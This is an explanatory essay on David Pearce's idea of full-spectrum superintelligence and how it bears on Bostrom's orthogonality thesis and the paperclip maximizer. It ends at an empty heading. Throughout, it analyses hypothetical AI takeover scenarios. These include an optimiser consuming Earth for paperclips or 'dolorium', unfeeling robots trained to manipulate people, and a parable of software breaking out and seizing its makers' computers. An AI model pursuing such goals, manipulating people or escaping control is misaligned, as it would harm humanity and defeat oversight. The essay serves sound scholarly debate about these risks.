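# Full-Spectrum Superintelligence: David Pearce's Concept and Its Dispute with the Paperclip Maximizer

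## The claim and the debate it entered

Full-spectrum superintelligence is the British philosopher David Pearce's name for a mind far beyond the human that masters both the formal properties of minds (their structure, reasoning and behaviour) and the subjective ones (how things feel from the inside). Pearce claims that a mind that cannot know what pain is like lacks part of intelligence, no matter how well it reasons or plans. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) sets out the idea at length, and *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020) summarises it as "Turing plus Shulgin". The mathematician Alan Turing stands for computation, and the chemist Alexander Shulgin, who invented psychedelic drugs and tried them on himself, stands for the first-hand exploration of experience.

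The dispute is partly about the word "superintelligence". Anyone may reserve the term for minds that feel, but doing so doesn't change what any machine can do. Pearce's particular target is the unfeeling machine that outwits humanity and destroys it in pursuit of some pointless goal, and he thinks such a machine would lack something real. Whether that lack would make it any less dangerous is a harder question.

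### Pearce and the abolition of suffering

Pearce studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford on a scholarship but left without a degree. In 1995 he published *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto arguing that people have a moral duty to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel. Three years later he founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is on the opposite side of much of this dispute. The association, now called Humanity+, promotes the use of technology to improve the human condition.

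Abolitionist transhumanists, Pearce's branch of the movement, want to use biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. Their main method would be to rewrite the genes that set mood and pain so that even the worst moments of a life were pleasant. Smaller dips in well-being would then warn of harm, as pain does now. Pearce lists this aim alongside ending ageing and disease in the abstract of the 2012 chapter.

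The programme explains why pain is central to Pearce's account of intelligence. He holds that all value rests on the pleasure-pain axis, the scale from agony to bliss, and he calls a state's place on that scale its hedonic tone. If he is right, a mind that has never felt anything doesn't know what makes anything matter, and he doesn't see how such a mind could count as superintelligent.

### What people meant by superintelligence in 2012

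The chapter appeared that year in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The editors had asked economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others to turn talk of a coming "singularity" (a radical break in human history brought on by accelerating technology) into a conjecture that evidence could refute. In an overview co-written with Pearce, they distinguish two scenarios that people had often conflated. In one, software improves itself until it surpasses humans. In the other, humans use genetic and other enhancements to become posthuman. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned that machine superintelligence could destroy humanity, wrote the chapter immediately before Pearce's. Readers had few other sources on long-term AI risk. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, recalled that writing on the subject had until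 then mostly been confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited collections such as this one, and journalists' books.

The software scenario goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

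Good didn't say what counts as an intellectual activity. Proving theorems clearly does, but his definition leaves open whether knowing what grief is like does too, and Pearce's whole case concerns that question.

A more exact definition came from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, in a 2007 paper called *Universal Intelligence*, which Pearce lists in his bibliography. They surveyed existing definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they wrote it as a formula:

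$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all computable environments, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simpler environments get more weight. The agent's score Υ is the weighted sum of its expected rewards. The formula doesn't refer to experience, so two agents that act alike in every environment get the same score, even if one is in agony and the other feels nothing.

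Pearce repeats Legg and Hutter's definition and more or less accepts it, but he broadens the meaning of "environments". The most challenging ones, he writes, "don't lie in the stars but in organic mind/brains". He thinks an intelligent agent should be able to navigate dreaming, vision, a bat's echolocation and the states that psychedelic drugs produce, and he calls each such range of possible experience a state-space of consciousness. This is a big change to the definition. A Legg-Hutter environment sends observations and rewards that any agent with an input channel can receive, but an agent that feels nothing has no way of entering a dream.

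### Any intelligence, any goal

The best-known statement of the view Pearce opposes appeared the same year. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this view the orthogonality thesis. He writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary," meaning that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

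Bostrom sets the thesis beside an idea from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who believes an umbrella will keep off the rain goes back for it only if they want to stay dry. If this is right in general, learning more facts, even about what is good or who is suffering, will not by itself give a machine a new goal. The machine would use those facts to pursue the goals it already had.

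Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. An agent could still have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or its workings could be so alien that nothing in them corresponds to belief or desire. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs in question. Pearce disputes this last possibility. He thinks that anyone who knows what agony is like knows that it matters, and that an agent without that knowledge doesn't fully understand the world.

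The disagreement is less deep at this point than the slogans suggest. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would accept great suffering on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan brilliantly, and planning is what Bostrom means by intelligence. Bostrom also grants that there might be objective moral facts which move anyone who fully comprehends them. He argues that his thesis would still hold, since a superb planner might lack "some faculty required for the full comprehension of the objective moral facts".

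That is close to a description of the machine Pearce has in mind. Pearce says it would not be superintelligent because it would lack a faculty, while Bostrom says it might lack one and still be superintelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what it will do. They could both be right about that, but they disagree about whether the gap would affect the machine's performance. Bostrom chose his definition because systems that fail some richer standard of reason might still be very powerful.

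Bostrom had used a broader definition earlier. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people "in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom, and social skills". Social skills presumably require some understanding of what other people think and feel. The paper leaves open whether an artificial mind would be conscious at all, so Bostrom evidently didn't think that this understanding had to come from having feelings.

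### The paperclip maximizer

That 2003 paper also contains the dispute's central example, the paperclip maximizer. This is an imagined, highly capable agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's telling, well-meaning programmers make a bad mistake in designing the goal, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It has no malice toward people, who die because it uses up what they need to live.

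Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine built to make paperclips would keep that goal. Critics may object that it would notice how silly the goal was and drop it. But the machine judges every plan by the number of paperclips it expects to result. Giving itself a better goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would reject that plan, and the more intelligent it is, the more reliably it would see why it should. Pearce denies that such a machine would be superintelligent, but Bostrom's argument about goals doesn't depend on whether we call it that.

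The origin of the paperclip example is less certain than most retellings suggest. The earliest confirmed text is a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for early transhumanists. He mentions in passing a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" and gives no sign that the idea is new. In the same thread he cites AIXI-tl, a formal agent designed by Hutter, as something that would be superhumanly effective, hostile and not sentient. So the lack of feeling was already part of the discussion nine years before Pearce's chapter.

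Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and it was on his website by 5 August, almost five months after Yudkowsky's message. Authors write conference papers well before they present them, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first. Yudkowsky remembers writing an even earlier, fuller version. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but no such message has publicly surfaced.

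Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the example. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly Paperclip Maximizer)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, he has since said that he meant a different failure, in which the builders aim at some other goal and the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks random to a human. The wiki renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer", after tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask for, so that readers would not imagine a badly worded instruction to make paperclips. How the machine got its goal makes little difference to Pearce's argument, because in both cases it pursues something worthless with great skill, and one can ask whether it understands what it is destroying.

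### Knowing about toothache and having one

A dentist who has never had toothache can know how bacteria reach the pulp of the tooth, which nerve carries the signal, how much anaesthetic will block it and what patients tend to say about the pain. This is formal knowledge. She could write it in a textbook, and a computer could store it and reason from it. If she then gets toothache herself, she gains phenomenal knowledge, which is knowledge of what an experience is like for the one who has it. Philosophers call the felt qualities themselves, such as the throb of the tooth or the look of red, qualia.

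Pearce thinks the dentist has learned a fact, namely that she is in pain. This is a first-person fact, about what a particular subject is experiencing, and he considers such facts as objective as the rest mass of the electron. He concludes that a mind that cannot access them is ignorant in the same sense as a mind that has never heard of electrons. He believes that today's digital computers cannot access them, and he calls these computers "digital zombies" because they behave intelligently but experience nothing.

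Psychologists make a second distinction, between cognitive empathy, which is correctly working out what another person feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling something similar in response. Suppose two people selling used cars both notice that a nervous young couple are afraid of losing a car to another buyer. One falsely tells them that somebody else is coming to see it at four. The other feels a little of the couple's anxiety herself and tells them to take their time. Both sellers have cognitive empathy, but only the second shows affective empathy.

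This distinction is a problem for Pearce. The faculty he considers important is perspective-taking, or "mind-reading", the ability to represent how things seem to another mind, and the dishonest seller is rather good at it. Pearce raises the extreme case himself: "Sociopaths know that their victims suffer. They just don't care." He answers that representation comes in degrees, and that someone who thinks another's agony doesn't matter has represented it badly. In effect, he claims that affective empathy is cognitive empathy done properly. Evidence about real people bears on this bold claim.

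### Three questions

Pearce's argument joins together several claims that could be true or false separately, and the dentist is a convenient way of pulling them apart.

Pearce excludes machines that feel nothing from superintelligence because he holds that understanding an experience requires having it. On this view, someone who has never had a toothache can't fully understand one, however much they read about it. If the view is wrong, a machine that feels nothing might still understand pain perfectly well, and Pearce's reason for excluding it fails.

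She may be gentler with her patients afterwards, but some people who have suffered badly go on to hurt others. For Pearce's claim to hold, a mind that fully felt what others feel would have to be unable to disregard it, not just less likely to. Otherwise, a full-spectrum superintelligence could know exactly what torture is like and order it anyway.

A dentist who has never been in pain can still drill a tooth well, because much of what makes her effective doesn't depend on that experience, though she may misjudge some patients in ways that a fellow sufferer would not. Would a machine that lacks feeling, and whatever understanding and concern feeling brings, be less able to achieve its goals? If not, the paperclip maximizer could fail every test of understanding that Pearce sets and still dismantle the planet.

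## The 2012 definition and its six criteria

*The Biointelligence Explosion* lists six criteria under the words "Full-Spectrum Superintelligence entails". Pearce calls the list provisional and non-exhaustive, so a mind could meet all six and still fall short. He mostly names kinds of ability without saying how much of each is required, and a healthy adult who can do algebra already has some of nearly all of them.

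Pearce first criticizes IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general ability they infer from this *g*. Pearce dismisses g as "just a statistical artefact of our culture-bound IQ tests". He contrasts it with Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which separates spatial, linguistic, musical, interpersonal and several other kinds. He admits that a rival model, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, is probably more popular among researchers, and he doesn't argue at length that Gardner is right. He needs only the idea that intelligence has several parts, because faster chips might then improve one part without improving the others.

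Pearce also says that any theory of general intelligence should be neutral between races, species and cultures, and should cover every possible state-space of consciousness. Few people would object to neutrality, but anyone who accepts the requirement about consciousness has agreed, before considering the six criteria, that dealing with experience is part of being intelligent.

### A unified world and a self

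The first criterion is the capacity to solve the binding problem. When a red ball rolls past, different groups of cells in the brain handle its edges, colour and motion, but the onlooker sees one red rolling ball. Nobody knows how the brain does this. Pearce cites *Binding and Consciousness* (1999), by Revonsuo and Newman, on the problem. He takes the idea that perceiving is a kind of simulation from Revonsuo's later book *Inner Presence*. On this view, the brain builds a world both in dreams and in waking life, and the senses keep the waking one consistent with the surroundings.

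To meet the criterion, a mind must run such a simulation in near real time and experience the objects in it as unified. Pearce thinks a bumblebee, whose brain is the size of a sesame seed, gets around clearly better than AlphaDog, a four-legged robot of the time.

Pearce's evidence that binding matters comes from two disabling neurological conditions. People with simultanagnosia can't see more than one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia can't see motion. But people with akinetopsia have lost the brain's processing of motion along with the experience of it, so their case can't show that losing the experience causes the disability. Pearce's criterion also combines two requirements, an accurate model of the world and a unified experience of it, and a machine might meet one and fail the other. An engineer could check whether a robot keeps an accurate, up-to-date model of a busy street,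 but nobody has a way to check whether the robot experiences one scene, or anything at all. Pearce does cite an opposing view from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that robots could behave intelligently with no inner model of the world.

Pearce goes further and conjectures that binding is a quantum effect. He argues that 1.3 billion Chinese people would not become one subject of experience however closely they cooperated, and he sees no reason why billions of neurons would if they are separate, as classical physics describes them. Quantum states can be indivisible wholes, so he proposes that each moment of unified experience is one such state spanning many neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that heat would destroy any large-scale state of this kind in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which critics consider far too brief for useful computing. Pearce accepts that the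 states are brief and replies that experience could be a succession of them, billions each second, with signals from the senses selecting which ones occur. "This is not a mainstream view," he concedes. In the online copy, which he revised up to 2016, he adds that a future form of interferometry, sensitive enough to detect quantum states in large molecules, should be able to refute the conjecture. If he is right, ordinary digital computers will never be conscious in any interesting sense. He also thinks they would be hopelessly slow at simulating a world, and he compares the task to factoring a 1,500-digit number, but he gives no calculation. Without one, the conjecture explains at most why computers don't feel, and leaves open how well they could perform practical tasks such as steering a robot across a street.

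The second criterion is a self, or at least a "functional equivalent of a person" that we could sensibly call intelligent. Pearce requires only synchronic identity, which means being one thing at a given moment, rather than a lasting soul. He contrasts this with dissociative identity disorder, severe schizophrenia and "your personal computer", in which he finds only separate algorithms and an operating system.

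Pearce later excludes a robot whose parts all serve one plan, even though the phrase "functional equivalent" seems broad enough to include it. He thinks that unified experience makes a mind one thing, and that a computer, which has none, is a mere assemblage. On his view, the computer therefore has no self to improve, and talk of its intelligence exploding is "just an anthropomorphic projection on our part".

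That conclusion doesn't follow. The last machine in Good's intelligence explosion would be equally capable whether or not a single self persisted through the process or existed at any stage of it. Natural selection has no self, yet it produced human brains from far simpler ones.

### Other minds, and what matters

Perspective-taking, the third criterion, has the clearest test. Pearce takes from Byrne and Whiten's *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988) the idea that primates became intelligent largely because they had to outwit and cooperate with one another. Doing this well requires tracking nested states of mind, as in "he believes that she hopes that they fear that he wants". Pearce thinks any realistic intelligence test for a social animal must include social understanding and cooperative problem-solving. Psychologists can set such tests, and language models already do well on some of them.

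Meeting this criterion wouldn't show that anybody was kind, and Pearce knew this before he wrote the chapter. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, the slides for an earlier talk, he considered the objection that empathy is only agreeableness, a personality trait. He answered that mind-reading is demanding mental work, sometimes needing five or six nested levels, and that people with a partial and selective gift for it make better interrogators and torturers. The chapter calls Machiavellian intelligence "an egocentric parody" of the impartial kind, but the criterion as he wrote it doesn't require impartiality, so a good torturer could meet it.

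Pearce says that a machine with no grasp of minds would have to fall back on physics to get the same results, and that solving the equations for all the particles in a human being would take longer than the age of the universe. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Pearce cites, describes an easier method called the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by supposing that it has certain beliefs and wants and will act sensibly on them. People do this with chess computers, and the method doesn't require the predictor to feel what the other party feels.

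Pearce also argues that people who hear a prediction about themselves can set out to falsify it. This is true, but the problem applies to every forecaster, including a sentient one. He grants that nobody needs a theory of mind to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today. He concludes that his case for the primacy of biological minds "isn't decisive" and recommends staying agnostic about whether robots will ever match human mind-reading.

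The fourth criterion is "a metric to distinguish the important from the trivial". Pearce contrasts savants who can name the weekday of any date with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. He cites nobody for this criterion and admits that what matters is "hugely contentious". Later in the chapter, he supplies the pleasure-pain axis as the metric.

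The example fits that metric badly, because mathematicians value Perelman's proof for how much it settles about three-dimensional spaces, not for its effect on anyone's pleasure or pain. A savant who delighted a roomful of people by naming the weekdays of dates might even score higher on Pearce's scale, at least in the short term.

A machine can also easily meet the criterion as written. The paperclip maximizer, for example, has a metric and applies it with perfect consistency. Pearce replies that a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, can play a role "functionally analogous to importance", but that nothing really matters to a machine that feels nothing. So the criterion needs two conditions that he left off the list. The metric must be the right one, and the mind must feel the importance that the metric assigns.

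### From dreams to IQ tests

The fifth criterion requires a mind to "navigate, reason logically about, and solve problems in" many state-spaces of consciousness. Pearce's examples include synaesthesia, humour, introspection and what ketamine users call the K-hole. His source is Shulgin, whose *PiHKAL* (1991) combines instructions for making drugs with notes on what it was like to take them. A lucid dreamer meets the criterion in a small way by noticing that she is dreaming and taking control of the dream.

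Pearce argues that evolution never used most of these drug-induced states to track anything in the world, so people who enter them have no concepts for what they find and come back sounding like babbling idiots. He doesn't claim that drugs reveal mystical truths, but he thinks making sense of such states is by far the biggest intellectual challenge there is.

Pearce imagines a sceptic raising the obvious objection that a drug state poses no problem anyone could solve, because such states track nothing outside the head and exploring them isn't a well-defined task for an agent of Legg and Hutter's kind. He replies that if mental states are physical states, experiences are as much a part of nature as anything else, and an agent that can't gather information about them is to that extent stupid. This reply shows that there are facts to learn about drug states, but not that only someone in the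 state can learn them, which is the question in the bat example. It also gives no way to judge an answer right or wrong, and without one it's hard to say what solving a problem in the K-hole would mean.

Pearce ends the criterion by requiring an ability to achieve goals in *all possible* state-spaces, which is also part of what makes the intelligence "super". He suspects that there are more than millions of these state-spaces, each as different from the others as sight is from hearing. Most people could meet a good part of the earlier requirements, but nobody comes close to meeting this one.

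The last criterion is "'Autistic', pattern-matching, rule-following, mathematico-linguistic intelligence", the kind that IQ tests measure. Pearce calls it "mind-blind" and cites the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's book *Mindblindness* (1995). Solving equations or writing software would meet the criterion. He considers this kind of intelligence necessary but not sufficient for curing disease, ending suffering and reaching the stars. It is the only one of the six that he thinks growing computer power will clearly accelerate. For the other five, he writes, "the picture is murkier".

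### The ideal behind the list

Later in the chapter, Pearce sets a much higher standard for an idealised full-spectrum superintelligence. It would understand all possible first-person perspectives, including those of minds in other galaxies, in regions of space too distant for us to observe, and in other branches of the quantum multiverse. It would weigh the significance of each perspective impartially and act accordingly.

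The six criteria don't require any of this. A mind can take other perspectives, as the third criterion requires, and still favour its own. The metric in the fourth need not count everybody's pain equally. None of the criteria concerns how the mind behaves, so a brilliant, perceptive egoist with wide experience of altered states could do very well on them. When Pearce claims that full-spectrum superintelligence is friendly, he is therefore relying on the ideal. At one point he suggests, as "one possible criterion", the spreading of extremely valuable experiences "on a cosmological scale". If that became part of the definition, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would fail for full-spectrum superintelligences simply because of what the term meant, which would not show whether it holds for other machines.

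Nothing could reach the ideal, because no signal arrives from most of the places where these minds would be. An unreachable ideal can still be useful, as frictionless planes are in physics, but this one has a worse problem. Pearce insists there is no "neutral" medium of thought in which to compare one state-space with another, yet his ideal mind has to weigh them all. The only common scale he offers is the pleasure-pain axis. He points out that the brain chemistry behind it extends from flatworms to humans, which is decent evidence about animals on Earth but little evidence about all possible minds.

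Pearce described the ideal before he listed the six criteria. In the slides for *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* (2011), he imagined a God-like mind that "would impartially weigh all possible first-person perspectives", from bumblebees to planet-sized "Jupiter brains". He also complained that IQ tests ignore other minds, but he didn't use the phrase "full-spectrum" or list the criteria. The talk predates the chapter, since PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, added its record of the talk on 18 March 2011.

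### Discovery or stipulation

Pearce opens his discussion of the term by calling "intelligence" a folk concept. He says any definition of it is a stipulation that doesn't "carve Nature at the joints", so his own must be one too. Yet he defends his definition as if it were a discovery, and likens ignorance of first-person perspectives to ignorance of the second law of thermodynamics.

It would be strange if I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine couldn't learn thermodynamics, and the gap would show in its work because its engines would fail. To make the same argument about a machine that lacks experience, one has to name a task it would fail. Pearce's candidates are mind-reading and the exploration of consciousness. If an unfeeling machine did badly only at exploring consciousness, a critic could fairly reply that Pearce had picked the one subject it was bound to fail.

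Even so, a stipulated definition can mark a real division in nature. Pearce's would do so if the first five abilities always came together, so that a mind without one of them did badly at the rest. Pearce believes something close to this. He thinks that mind-reading depends on having a unified simulated world in which to place other people, and that language and mathematics run on top of that world like a slow program on a fast machine. Evidence could count against these claims. Pearce already accepts that formal intelligence can exist alone, since he thinks computers have it and lack the other five abilities. If a machine without feeling turned out to read minds well, perspective-taking would also be separable from the rest, and it would be harder to see the list as more than a collection of abilities that Pearce values.

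### Nourbakhsh's response

Most chapters in Eden and colleagues' volume are followed by a reply, and the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh wrote the one to Pearce. He criticizes how Pearce expects people to reach superintelligence and doesn't discuss the six criteria. Pearce imagines people editing their own genes, using software to test each change before they make it. Nourbakhsh objects that the software would have to simulate a whole altered human being in a realistic world. He calls this simulator the Everything Engine and thinks that steady progress in computing speed will not produce it. He finds the same faith in a sudden leap among people who expect software to improve itself into superintelligence.

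Nourbakhsh's best argument comes from his own field, robotics. In the 1980s roboticists tried to build robots from the bottom up, getting simple behaviours right before adding layers of more complicated ones. The second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the original engineering. He expects people who edit themselves to spend more and more of their time undoing earlier edits.

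Pearce's chapter contains an example of the problem. Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor called NR2B, and the mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who made the same change might offset the added sensitivity with a low-pain version of another gene, SCN9A. He concedes that the factors to consider would "soon snowball", but he trusts powerful software to cope with them, and Nourbakhsh doubts that it could.

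Nourbakhsh also objects that permanent happiness would stop being happiness and become drudgery. This objection is weaker, because Pearce rejects uniform bliss as inconsistent with intelligent action and wants lives that still vary, but only between good and better. The point about layers is much harder to answer, but it bears on whether anyone could build a full-spectrum superintelligence by Pearce's method. His definition can be clear even if nothing ever satisfies it.

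### The word "autistic"

Pearce calls the sixth kind of intelligence "autistic", and much of his argument depends on that label. He writes that autistic intelligence "cannot begin to understand its own mind", and he compares autistic people's supposed inability to take the intentional stance with the ignorance of classical computers. He says IQ tests were designed by people who score abnormally high on Baron-Cohen's questionnaire for autistic traits, and he calls the paperclip maximizer "recognisably autistic". He uses autism as evidence from real people that formal reasoning can flourish without an understanding of minds.

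The idea goes back to an experiment that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith reported in *Does the Autistic Child Have a "Theory of Mind"?* (1985). A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Most of the typically developing children, and most of those with Down's syndrome, correctly pointed to the basket. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was. The other four answered correctly, so the result doesn't support a claim about all autistic people.

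In their 2019 review of the later research, *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau reported that some of the original findings had failed to replicate. They also reported that different tests of mind-reading often did not agree with one another or account for people's empathy and social behaviour. Autistic groups do score lower on average on many such tests, but scoring lower is very different from having no conception of one's own mind.

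Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, made a different objection in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012). He argued that when an autistic person and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, and he called this the double empathy problem. A psychologist who tests only the autistic person will miss the non-autistic person's part in the misunderstanding.

Crompton and colleagues tested a version of this in *Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer Is Highly Effective* (2020). People passed a story along chains of eight, as in the game of telephone. All-autistic chains kept the details about as well as all-non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost them faster. In a larger study of 311 people, *Information Transfer Within and Between Autistic and Non-autistic People* (2025), Crompton and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds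 of chain. The later result weakens the idea that the problem lies in mixing autistic and non-autistic people, at least for passing on information. It doesn't support Pearce's view, because autistic chains did about as well as non-autistic ones in both studies. However, retelling a story uses only some of the skills he has in mind.

Pearce's own view of pain gives a stronger reason to stop calling computers autistic. An autistic woman who burns her hand is in agony and knows it. By his standards, she has direct access to the kind of fact he says computers can't reach, however hard she finds it to read other people. Calling both her and the computer autistic confuses difficulty in reading others with a complete lack of experience, which is what his case against machines depends on.

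The sixth criterion is unaffected if we call it formal intelligence instead. The criticism that IQ tests ignore social skill also still holds, because anyone can check it by reading the test questions. But Pearce would have to show directly that an unfeeling machine would be unable to examine and improve itself, because he could no longer infer this from people who reason brilliantly without understanding their own minds.

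### From six criteria to a sum

Pearce later shortened the list to "Turing plus Shulgin". The slogan appears at the top of the online text of his 2020 chapter, which he last updated in 2026, so some of the wording may be newer than the book. He argues there that general intelligence can't sensibly be narrower than human intelligence, and that some humans spend much of their lives exploring consciousness, so he requires both halves of the slogan "at the very minimum". *An Organic Singularity*, his undated set of slides, uses the same formula and adds a prediction that software-based minds are physically impossible.

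The compression changed what Pearce means by solving the binding problem. In the 2012 list, a mind solves it by having unified experiences, as a bumblebee perhaps does. In the later text, he writes that "we'll need to solve" it, and explain why consciousness exists at all, before anyone can achieve full-spectrum AI. Here he seems to mean finding a scientific explanation. A bee may have unified experiences without a theory of binding, and a machine with no experiences might conceivably discover such a theory, although Pearce finds it hard to make sense of that suggestion.

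Pearce also admits that the division between the mind's formal and subjective halves "cannot be entirely clean", because otherwise people couldn't mention their experiences at all. When someone says that a tooth hurts, the feeling has somehow helped to move the lips. Pearce follows the philosopher Galen Strawson in thinking that physics describes only how matter behaves, and that experience is what matter is in itself. But he also holds that the equations of physics leave out nothing about how matter behaves. If so, a machine with a complete formal description of the person with toothache could in principle predict every word they say about the pain, though in practice this would take too much calculation.

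By 2024, Pearce had recast the slogan as a sum. His slides for a talk, *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, add together "Zombie ASI", neurochips and "Supersentient, Genetically Rewritten Biological Minds". He defines ASI (artificial superintelligence) as hypothetical software that radically surpasses all humans in most or all intellectual tasks, and he counts large language models such as ChatGPT among the zombies.

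Pearce had already applied the word "superintelligence" to machines that feel nothing in 2012, when he wrote about connecting "narrow-spectrum" digital superintelligence to human brains, so this use is not a new concession. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he insisted that nothing incapable of learning about experience could be superintelligent at all. Readers who notice only that stricter use will think he expects less of unfeeling machines than he does.

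The sum of human and machine also fits poorly with Pearce's second criterion, which requires all the intelligence to belong to a single self. Suppose a woman with a neurochip asks the machine how to cure a disease, and it finds a treatment by reasoning she could never have followed. It isn't obvious that the chip makes them one mind, any more than a phone would. If the pair counts as a full-spectrum superintelligence anyway, then the machine can do most of the planning without feeling anything, and its goals matter as much as they did before.

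## The paperclip maximizer: Pearce's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Pearce makes several claims about the paperclip maximizer, often together. He says it would be a narrow savant, not a superintelligence. It would be bad at reading minds, so people could outwit it. And it would revise its goal if it ever found out what agony and bliss are like. These claims are separate, and they fit together less well than he suggests. If the machine is a digital zombie that can never learn what agony is like, it will never make the discovery that he expects to change its goal.

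### A savant, or malware

In his 2020 chapter, Pearce asks whether an unfeeling digital mind could have general intelligence. He suggests "savantism", "tool AI" (software that does limited jobs for its users) and "polymorphic malware" are better descriptions. Polymorphic malware is malicious software that rewrites its own code as it spreads, so virus scanners fail to recognise it.

Pearce still objects that ranking outcomes isn't the same as knowing which of them matter. To show the difference, he imagines a world physically identical to ours in which nobody feels anything. Surgeons there still give anaesthetics, which waste taxpayers' money because the patients feel no pain. People still rank being boiled in oil as the worst possible fate, but it doesn't matter when it happens to them.

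Pearce calls this world fanciful because he thinks feelings help to cause what people do. The example still doesn't show any lack of ability, because its surgeons are as skilful as ours. The comparison with malware has the same weakness, since a computer virus can shut down a hospital without any understanding of what a hospital is.

He also asks what a self-improving program would think it was optimising when it edited itself. For the paperclip maximizer, the answer is simply the number of paperclips it expects to exist.

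### Could people outwit it?

The claim about mind-reading matters more for safety. Pearce wrote in 2012 that a rogue AI of the classical kind would be vulnerable to the "low cunning" of apes like us, and to the higher cunning of our enhanced descendants. In the LessWrong debate the following year, he said highly social beings would understand the paperclip maximizer better than it understood them.

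One commenter answered with a story. A traveller comes to a village where several dozen people are bending wire into paperclips by hand. Clippy, the village's therapist and life coach, has persuaded them to do it, mostly by trading advice on their personal problems for their labour. Clippy is useless with machinery, so it can't build a machine to make the paperclips, and it found the wire rather than making it.

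The story shows that wanting paperclips doesn't stop an agent from being good with people. It doesn't show that a machine without feelings could become good with people, which Pearce doubts. But he hedges that doubt in the same passage of the 2012 chapter, warning that scheming humans could program or train unfeeling robots to manipulate others, and that we underestimate "the risks of zombie infestation" at our peril.

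Pearce also uses a parable to argue that software would struggle to defeat its makers. He imagines that we discover we are living in a computer simulation and then become explosively superintelligent, and he asks whether we could work out how our simulators think, break out of our world and take over their computers. He admits that this is hard to rule out altogether, but he thinks the practical obstacles might be impossible to overcome. He thinks a program plotting against humanity would be in much the same position.

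The comparison suits a program isolated from the outside world, because the people in the parable know nothing of the world outside theirs and have to guess at its physics and its inhabitants' minds. A program that runs a factory, answers customers and has read most of what its makers wrote starts with far more information.

### Bliss or misery from the same machine

In the 2012 chapter, Pearce also concedes that someone might program an unfeeling optimiser to convert the world's matter and energy into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible, or into its opposite, "dolorium". The optimiser would do this "without the slightest insight into the significance of what it was doing". Pearce calls this "at least a notional risk".

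This concedes that the same machine, with the same skill, could serve opposite goals, which is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. A machine that could fill the world with misery could presumably also fill it with paperclips, which are simpler to make. So the machine's ignorance of what it is doing offers no protection by itself, and Pearce needs the further claim that people could outwit it.

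Even a machine that did understand might not leave people as they are. Pearce allows that a full-spectrum superintelligence might rebuild your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", though he says it couldn't wantonly hurt you. On LessWrong he said he couldn't rule out that it would convert humanity into utilitronium. He added that if he expected a sudden machine takeoff and didn't want to be converted, he might regard classical utilitarian AI researchers (those who think we should maximise total happiness) as a severe existential risk.

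### Jane's hamburger

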